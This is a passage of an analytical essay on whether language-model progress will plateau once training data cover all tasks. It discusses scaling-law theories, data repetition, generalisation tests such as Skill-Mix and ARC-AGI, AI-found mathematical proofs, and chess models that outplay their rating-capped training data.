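Up to 100,000 examples, the two cases are hard to tell apart. The model learns the same tasks in the same order, and the unlearned shares are 2.5% and 1.9%. A researcher who had only the first part of the curve couldn't tell whether it would end. This limits what we can infer about premise 2 from the smooth curves of language models so far.

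In a footnote to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor claim an upper limit "regardless of sample efficiency", which holds for the list of 100 tasks but not for the endless list. On the list of 100 tasks, a training method that needs 10 examples per task instead of 100 reaches the same final performance, but after about 160,000 examples instead of 1.6 million. On the endless list, learning never ends, and the better method always has the same effect as ten times as much data, so a model that uses it stays ahead permanently.

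Real tasks won't all need the same number of examples. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with artificial data built from nested rules. The learning curve for such data is S-shaped, with little progress at first, and the number of examples needed before progress speeds up grows exponentially with the number of levels of nesting. A common task with deep structure could therefore take longer to learn than a rare, shallow one.

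### The quantization model

The worked example is a simple version of a theory about neural networks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and is usually smaller than a task. Translating French, for example, would draw on many quanta.

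"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" makes three assumptions. First, a network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned. Second, some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first. Third, the fraction of predictions that the k-th most useful quantum helps with follows a power law, proportional to 1/k^(1+α).

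The scaling laws then follow in a few steps. Let the loss on a prediction be b before the network has learned the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A network that knows the first n quanta has loss a on the predictions they help with and b on the rest. The rest make up a share proportional to n^(−α), so the average loss is:

Lₙ ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C of them, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If each quantum needs τ examples, the network can learn quantum n once D × pₙ reaches τ. The number of quanta learned then grows as (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). This is Hutter's exponent, and the 1/k² list is the case α = 1. The same exponent applies to a single pass through the data if rare quanta take proportionally more training steps.

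In this theory, the overall curve is smooth because it averages over thousands of small jumps. For any single quantum, more data has no effect until the amount reaches a threshold, where performance jumps, and further data has no effect after that.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. The network receives a string of 100 bits and has to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. There are 500 subtasks, each with its own three positions, and extra bits in the input indicate which subtask applies. The kth most common subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

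The average loss fell along the predicted power laws as the networks or the training sets grew. On individual subtasks, the loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The rarest subtask makes up about one example in 17,000, so 200,000 examples would almost certainly include all 500 subtasks. The training sets went up to 25 times that size, and the networks kept learning subtasks that had long been present in the data. Premise 3 therefore fails here in trained networks as well as in the theory, though Michaud and colleagues designed the problem to have the structure their theory assumes.

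The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, a family of different sizes trained on the same text. The loss fell suddenly at a particular model size for some tokens, but gradually for most. They suggest that tokens with a gradual fall depend on many quanta, just as a person's height depends on many genes. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both sudden and gradual improvement fit it. They acknowledge that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

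They also tried to find the quanta. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, training on either should change its parameters in similar ways. They therefore grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each would change the parameters of the smallest Pythia model. Many groups made sense, such as one whose predictions all continued a numerical sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory. But α is the exponent minus 1, so the theory predicts an α of 0.08, and a measurement this uncertain can hardly distinguish that from zero or from 0.25.

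The theory can also be checked against fitted scaling exponents. It implies that the data exponent is α/(1+α), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. The original Chinchilla formula roughly agrees. Its parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value is 0.28. In the more reliable re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the parameter exponent is 0.35 and the data exponent is 0.37, well above the 0.26 that the theory implies. At least one of the theory's simplifying assumptions must be wrong for those models. One candidate, which Michaud and colleagues point out, is the assumption that extra parameters only add room for more quanta, because in practice larger networks also learn more from each example.

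Another simplifying assumption is that quanta are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this leaves out how skills build on and combine with one another. It also argues that the quanta researchers have found often don't correspond to skills a person could interpret.

### Where the frequencies might come from

Both theories take the power law as given. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive it. Brill represents each possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions, and connects two neighbouring points if the same rule handles both. Each connected cluster is a subtask. Brill treats the connections as random because a general-purpose learner's input format has no special relation to the structure of the world.

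Percolation theory describes the clusters that form when points on a grid are connected at random. If connections are rare, the clusters are small and separate. Above a critical density of connections, one giant cluster spreads through the grid. At the critical density, clusters of all sizes exist, and in six or more dimensions the size of the kth largest is proportional to 1/k². This is the distribution in the worked example, and it gives a data exponent of 0.5.

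Brill's theory also accounts for dense sampling. At the critical density, each cluster has an effective dimension of four, so halving the distance between neighbouring training points takes 16 times as many points. This cuts the error within a subtask fourfold for a method that copies the nearest training example. A typical neural network can interpolate between examples, so its error falls 16-fold. The network's errors on familiar subtasks therefore shrink faster than the share of subtasks it has yet to learn, and that share determines the learning curve.

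Above the critical density, one cluster dominates the data, so there is effectively a single task. That task appears in the first example, and all further improvement comes from sampling it more densely. For such data, premise 2 is trivially true and premise 3 is false.

The derivation assumes that real data are near the critical density, but Brill admits that the theory has no mechanism that would drive them there. He argues that people end up near it by choosing datasets worth learning from. Far below the critical density, data look random and a model can only memorise them, while far above it they are very inefficient to learn. He cites a study that found almost disconnected groups of related concepts across many languages, which he takes as a sign that language might consist of separate clusters. His experiments confirmed the predicted curves, but they used a nearest-neighbour method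 on data simulated from the theory, so they mainly check the mathematics. The Chinchilla exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 are below the predicted 0.5. Brill takes this to mean that language models could still become more efficient with data, but it could equally mean that text is not at the critical density.

### Getting more from the same data

The argument about coverage concerns new data, but developers can also train longer or differently on the data they have. They have a growing incentive to do so. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples.

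The simplest approach is to train on the same text several times. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a few passes are nearly as good as fresh text, but that the benefit then declines sharply. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains the simplest version of their formula. The second pass through n tokens counts as nδ new tokens, where δ is below 1, the third counts as nδ², and so on, so the total never exceeds n/(1 − δ). If δ were 0.8, for example, endless repetition would be worth five times the original data.

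Later experiments contradict this formula's prediction that extra passes become useless but never harmful. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that the loss goes back up after too many passes, and Kim and colleagues found the same. The model overfits, meaning it learns accidental features of the training text that don't help with new text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about such cases and left most of them out when they fitted the formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares the loss after repeated passes with the loss that the same amount of fresh text should give, and finds that the gap widens faster with each further pass.

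How soon overfitting begins depends on the training settings, so the whole loss curve is hard to predict. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) argues for studying its lowest point instead, which is much more stable. Similarly, Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest loss that each training method could reach on 200 million tokens of web text, assuming unlimited computing power.

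With standard settings, making the models bigger soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues got past this plateau, which looked like a limit of the data, by increasing weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the parameters and so discourages memorising. The best value for the large models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

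Kim and colleagues beat that limit too, by averaging the predictions of several models. Each model had 300 million parameters and was trained on the same text, and they differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. Three of them together beat the 3.43 that a single model of unlimited size was estimated to reach. The estimated limit for an unlimited number of them was 3.34, and 3.27 after further tuning with more passes over the data and less weight decay, which made each model overfit more on its own. They suggest that a single model tends to settle on one of several useful features in the data, while separately trained models settle on different ones.

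The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of larger models and averaging. Most of the gain doesn't require running a bigger system after training. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate eight others, kept 83% of the benefit.

Researchers have since gone further. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes an ensemble of models with 18 billion parameters in total that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adding random gaps to the input text, on top of strong weight decay, helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. The effect on benchmarks was less clear. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would give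 50%.

Xu and colleagues also tested formulas for the loss when text is scarce. They trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, using the best settings they could find for each combination. Extra text lowered the loss more for large models, presumably because small ones lacked the capacity to learn as much from it. In the Chinchilla formula, the reduction is the same for every model size. A formula based on the quantization model fitted much better. Using results for up to 300 million tokens, it predicted the loss at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

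In their fitted formula, the excess loss of a model of unlimited size falls as D^(−0.125), so ten times as much text removes about a quarter of it. In the quantization model, that exponent corresponds to frequencies that fall as 1/k^1.14, a much longer tail of rare quanta than in the worked example. More text would therefore keep helping for a very long time, but slowly. However, these experiments were small compared with the Chinchilla runs, the smallest of which used 5 billion tokens, and nobody can be sure that the pattern holds at the scale of leading models.

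Repetition can even beat fresh data in later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* studied models trained on worked examples of long reasoning. It found that, for the same number of training steps, many passes over a small set could work better than a single pass over a larger one. In such cases, if new data doesn't improve performance, it may only mean that the model can still learn more from the old data.

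Grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022 in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets*, is an extreme case of late learning. A network fits all its training examples but fails on new ones. Then, after much more training on the same examples, it begins to get the new ones right. Coverage doesn't change in the meantime, so anyone who stopped training before the improvement would have underestimated what the network could learn from the data. However, grokking is weak evidence about language models, because it was found on small algorithmic problems, and in the experiments on web text, training for too long made the loss worse.

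None of these methods can supply an example of a task that has never appeared in the data. On the endless list, a million examples leave 0.8% of encounters unlearned, but only 0.07% involve tasks that are missing from the data altogether. Better training could therefore eliminate most of the unlearned share. If premise 1 is true and models can't do tasks outside their data, that share could never fall below 0.07% without new data.

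### How finely to divide tasks

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on what counts as one task, and the usual examples don't settle this. Adding numbers could be a single task, or adding two-digit numbers could be a separate task from adding ten-digit ones. In his slides *Intuitions on language models*, Wei, then at OpenAI, describes predicting the next word as learning millions of tasks at once. His examples include completing "The capital of Azerbaijan is", which tests world knowledge, and predicting where a comma goes in a biography of Joe Biden. He says the possible tasks "can be arbitrary".

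If tasks are defined broadly, as arithmetic, translation and world knowledge, for example, premise 2 is plausible, because a large collection of text probably contains nearly all the broad tasks that people write about. But premise 3 is then clearly false. A model's training data includes the task of recalling facts if it has been trained on text that names the capital of France, but the model still needs text about Azerbaijan to learn that country's capital.

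If tasks are defined narrowly enough, premise 3 becomes reasonable. Once a model has learned that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan, another sentence stating this adds almost nothing. But premise 2 then requires the data to contain every fact and every way of using a comma, and new facts arise every day. Premise 1 also becomes less plausible, because if each sum is its own task, a model that has learned to add constantly does tasks that are not in its data.

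So the argument may use "task" broadly in premise 2 and narrowly in premise 3. If it works only because the meaning changes, it can't establish a plateau, since relabelling the tasks changes neither the data nor the learning curve.

The best way to repair the argument is to use quanta as the tasks. Premise 3 is then true by definition once a quantum has passed its threshold. Premise 2 becomes the claim that the list of quanta is finite and that the data will eventually contain enough examples of each. This is coherent, and nobody has shown it to be false. But even if the list is finite, performance may not plateau in practice. With a million quanta, frequencies proportional to 1/k² and a threshold of 100 examples, learning would end after about 160 trillion examples. Even if each example were only one token long, that would be over 100 times as much text as Hoffmann and colleagues used to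 train Chinchilla.

Gains in average performance may become negligible long before the list ends. On the endless list, going from a million examples to 100 million raises the share of encounters the model can handle from 99.2% to 99.9%, which would look like a plateau on most charts. The number of tasks it has learned still rises from 78 to 780. Task 500 will already have appeared two or three times in the first million examples, but someone who needs help with it would see no improvement until the model had trained on about 41 million.

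## Whether models can do tasks that their data lack

Whether premise 1 is true, that a model does well only on tasks in its training data, depends on what counts as new.

### Three kinds of novelty

A problem may be a new instance of a familiar task, such as a sum that nobody has written down before. It may require a new combination of familiar skills, such as explaining compound interest in a limerick. Or the task itself may be new, such as winning a game that someone invented last week.

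Premise 1 allows that models can handle new instances of tasks in their data. A model that couldn't would fail every test on held-out data, and nobody claims that language models do. People disagree about whether models can also handle combinations and new tasks.

Combinations of skills are a problem for the coverage argument whether or not they count as tasks. If each combination is a separate task, there are too many for any dataset to contain, so premise 2 fails. If combinations don't count as tasks, premise 1 still allows a model with a thousand skills to do trillions of things that have no examples in its training data.

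### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often restate premise 1 as the claim that neural networks can interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. This distinction is precise when the data have one dimension. If the training examples are houses of 50 to 200 square metres, predicting the price of a 120-square-metre house is interpolation, and doing so for a 400-square-metre house is extrapolation.

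With more dimensions, the usual definition relies on the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point probably falls inside the hull of N earlier points only if N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. That is roughly 10¹³ points for 100 dimensions and more than 10²⁷ for 200.

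Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that a model therefore has to extrapolate even when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

The results are similar for real images. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each picture in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers per picture, 90% of the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 numbers, 26% were inside, and with 30, 1% were. Image classifiers still do well on pictures outside the hull.

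Almost any neural network that passes an ordinary test can extrapolate in the geometric sense, which means handling inputs outside the convex hull of its training data. Such inputs don't have to involve a new task, since even a new photograph of a cat can be outside the hull. When critics say that language models can't extrapolate, they usually mean roughly that the models can't depart far from the patterns in their data, but there is no agreed way to measure that distance.

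### More combinations than text

The number of ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000 is:

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 × 10¹²

RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains at most about 50 billion sentences. If every sentence illustrated a different set of five skills, the collection would contain only 0.6% of the possible sets. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten skills.

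In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used this fact to test whether chatbots can combine skills in ways they haven't seen. They listed 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A chatbot received a random topic and k random skills, and had to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences that illustrated all the skills. When the topic was duelling and the skills included metaphor and everyday physics, GPT-4 compared the certainty of victory to that of a falling object. The researchers tried the test themselves with four skills and took over seven minutes per answer.

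Under the strictest grading, which left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill, GPT-4 earned full marks on 95% of combinations of two skills, 48% of four, 12% of five and 8% of six. GPT-3.5 did so on 40% of combinations of two skills and none of four. The LLaMA-2 models scored zero with three.

To find out how many of GPT-4's successes were new, Yu and colleagues estimated how often each combination should occur in RedPajama. On average, a given skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and a given topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with five given skills and a given topic is at most:

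0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

At most 7% of the five-skill combinations should therefore be in the text. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations, even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen. With six skills the bound is 0.1%, so nearly all of its successes were on new combinations. With four skills, the same formula predicts that each combination appears about five times, so it can't show that any of the successes were on new ones.

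This argument has weaknesses. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and if they contained ten times as many sentences as RedPajama, the five-skill result would no longer support the argument. The six-skill result still would, but it rests on eight successes at most. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills, counted the best of three attempts, and used GPT-4 as the grader, though they also checked samples by hand. Still, the results suggest that in 2023 the best model could already combine familiar skills in new ways, while smaller ones mostly couldn't.

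Yu and colleagues built on a theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal in which making a model ten times bigger roughly doubles the number of skills it can combine. If the theory is right, a model could keep gaining abilities long after its data had covered every basic skill.

### Small models with known training data

It is easier to establish what is new to a model if you create all of its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model saw up to 16 example pairs (x, y), where x is another list of eight numbers and y is their weighted sum plus some noise:

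y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The model had to predict the next y from the earlier pairs. The researchers trained models on anywhere from a few tasks to about a million, then tested them on values of w that were not in the training data.

The researchers could calculate the predictions of two good strategies. The first is to remember every training value of w and check which ones fit the examples. This is the best possible strategy for the training tasks, but it does badly on new ones. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples alone and works for any w.

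When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had memorized them and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks it behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 (2¹⁵) it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

When the data contained fewer tasks than a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, additional examples of the same tasks pushed the model towards remembering the tasks in its data and made it worse at new ones. Above the threshold, additional examples made it better at new tasks. This contradicts premise 3 as well as premise 1, because the model kept improving at tasks outside its data even though the data gained no new tasks.

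The threshold also grew slowly, roughly doubling each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of w, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the possible values of w densely grows exponentially with that length. The variety a model needs to learn the general method may thus be far less than full coverage.

A defender of premise 1 can reasonably object that all of these tasks are linear regression, so the new ones are only new instances of one task. But by that description, a model that remembers 64 values of w has also covered linear regression, even though it fails on most linear regression problems.

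Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, obtained a much more pessimistic result. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their models learned two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In one experiment, the training data contained three of the four ways to perform two operations in a row, and the test used the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice.

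The models were right 100% of the time on the combinations they had trained on, but only 0.01% of the time on the new combination, even though they had seen both operations. They wrote the correct intermediate steps and then gave the wrong answer. The opposite happened when models that had trained only on replacing letters and then moving one were told to do these in reverse order. They wrote out the steps in the old order but still got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were copying patterns. The results were similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and for two existing language models trained further on the same kind of data.

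These models trained on many strings but at most three combinations of operations. The transformer in the regression experiment also failed when it had trained on so few tasks, so the two results are compatible. When examples of the missing kind made up about 0.015% of the data in further training, the models quickly learned it. This is consistent with premise 1 as worded, since the models did need some examples, but it suggests that a model needs very few when it can already do the parts of a task.

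Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let B be the largest possible loss and Δ the distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Then, with high probability:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks as the data grow

The theorem sets an upper limit on the loss but no lower limit, so it is compatible with perfect performance on new tasks. For a task that never appears in training, Δ is 1 and the upper limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss.

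The training loss doesn't determine what a model does outside its data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. They then gave it openings that broke the second rule, such as "abaa", which have zero probability in the training data. In 43.7% of cases the model still completed the string with equal numbers of a's and b's, as in "abaabb". Two other models, which the researchers had pushed towards or away from this behaviour, reached the same test loss but balanced the a's and b's at very different rates.

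How well a model performs on unfamiliar input therefore depends partly on the kind of solution its architecture and training favour. Its behaviour on new tasks may also still be changing when its loss curve is flat.

### ARC-AGI

The best-known test of whether systems can do new tasks comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, high skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. A good test therefore has to use tasks that the system couldn't have prepared for.

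Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about five minutes each.

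ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) scores each level by dividing a good human player's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

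The scores have risen very quickly. The table combines the foundation's own history with later results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest result | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best leading model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.5% |
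| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept between turns | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner | 72.56% |

The March scores were very low. In a game with five levels, a player who matched human efficiency on the easy first level and finished no others would have scored 6.7%. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the more generous set-up.

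Some of the early failure had little to do with the tasks being new. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The original scores therefore depended on the models' memory as well as on how they handle new tasks.

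The foundation's explanation of the earlier progress favours premise 1. It believes that developers' training data came to cover ARC-AGI-1 and 2 densely, by accident or on purpose. A model can invent similar puzzles by the million, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's code for colours, such as 3 for green, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but not how much of the score they explain.

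The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this. They published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones different. They also had a test for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, which the foundation had warned about. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says that we don't know how robust the ability is, or much about how the system works. More is public about a contest entry that Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It uses an open language model and trains no parameters on the test games. It tests possible rules in short bursts of actions, and records in files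 which ones it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. However, one version used reinforcement learning beforehand, so it had some practice.

The information about each game came from playing it, much as the information about w came from the examples in the prompt. A model can therefore do a task that its training data lack if it can collect data on the task while doing it. Premise 1 is false if each private game counts as a task, but a defender can still say that training covered the task if it is "work out how an unfamiliar grid game works".

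Narayanan and Kapoor said in the original essay that they leaned towards scepticism because models scored poorly on benchmarks of this sort. That reason largely no longer applies to the best current systems, but it is still a fair point about pretraining alone. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the latest language models in March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning first.

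### Proofs that nobody had written

Puzzles and games are easy to make, so one can always suspect that a developer made similar ones for training. A developer can't put the solution to an open problem in mathematics into the training data, because nobody knows it yet.

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. For any ε above zero, it should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

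The Jacobian conjecture is about functions built from polynomials. For each function, a certain determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials reverses the function. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

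In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that the company's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

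No training set contained these solutions, because they didn't exist yet. But the training data presumably contained the problems, many failed or partial attempts, and most of the techniques a mathematician would try, so the proofs may be new combinations of known steps. They would still be striking, since people also prove most theorems by combining known steps. If every new combination counts as a task, the proofs refute premise 1.

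A defender can reply that proving theorems is a task the data cover. Textbooks and journals contain many proofs, and developers also train models on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture would then be a new instance of a familiar task, like a sum nobody has written down before.

This reply is consistent, but it defines the task so broadly that premise 3 fails, as it does for recalling facts. The data covered theorem proving long before models were good at it, and models then progressed from school exercises to problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

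The reply also makes premise 1 very hard to refute. Whatever a model does, someone can describe it broadly enough to match something in the data, as "playing games" or, if necessary, "solving problems". Because premise 1 is then compatible with every possible success, we can't use it to predict when the successes will end.

The premise becomes testable if its defenders decide how to divide up tasks before they see the results. The foundation's program-length test is one way to do that. Another is the rule in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and the field gives exact feedback on correctness. Marcus similarly expects the best performance where answers can be verified. It would be evidence against this version of the premise if models became equally good in a field with little written knowledge and no reliable way to check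 answers. The three mathematical results don't test it, because mathematics has both ample written knowledge and a reliable way to check answers.

### How much practice models need

Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, acknowledges in *large language models are general but not that general* that language models are far more general than earlier systems. But he observes that a model trained on the whole public web still struggled to adopt some writing styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably, and he complains that developers then have to find or generate data for each niche. People may do better because they learn continuously from feedback or have better ways of representing what they see.

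Ng is probably right that people still get more general ability than models do out of less text and practice. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute this, because the score counts the actions a player takes within a game but not earlier practice. A model that needed a million practice games could get the same score as one that needed none. Human players also have years of experience with objects and games, but most have read far less than a language model has and have never practised on puzzles like these.

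The implications for a plateau are less clear. If models generalise poorly, developers have to pay for data or practice environments for each new kind of task, and progress will be uneven. But poor generalisation also makes additional data more valuable, as long as the data still lack some tasks. Ng himself expects such piecemeal improvements, together with the limited generalisation that models do show, to keep progress rapid.

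## Whether a model can do better than the people who produced its data

If a model that learns by imitating people cannot outperform them, their skill would limit its performance on every task the data cover. Chess is a good way to test whether such a model can do better, because players have ratings and websites keep records of their games.

### Chess players below a rating cap

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They never saw a board or the rules, and they got no reward for good moves.

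The researchers rated each model from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, counting each draw as half a win.

The two successful models needed a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors the moves it rates most likely. If a model gives a move probability p, it plays that move with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would. If it gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, then at T = 0.1 it plays the first 79% of the time and the third less than 1% of the time. At T = 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, it almost always plays the most likely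 move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat its best author at T = 1. They assume that k players contribute equally to the data in every position. The model then plays each move with the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ

A low temperature can avoid this. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time. Otherwise, one always makes blunder A and the other always makes blunder B. Averaged over the two players, the right move has a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At T = 1 the model is right 40% of the time, like the players, but near T = 0 it is almost always right. The same thing happens with a single player who knows the right move but sometimes slips at random.

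Changing the temperature requires no new data or training. Even if a model's loss has reached the irreducible error, so that more games couldn't improve its predictions, it may still play much better at a lower temperature.

In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the gain came from a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder in different positions.

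### When a vote helps

Playing the likeliest move amounts to holding a vote among the players. Suppose each player chooses the right move 60% of the time and there is only one tempting wrong move. If the players choose independently, the chance that at least three out of five are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If 101 players are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many players vote.

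Real players are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 30% of positions contain a trap that everyone falls into, and in the other 70% each player is independently right six times out of seven. Each player is still right 60% of the time overall.

| | One player | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| Shared traps in 30% of positions | 60% | 68% | 70% |
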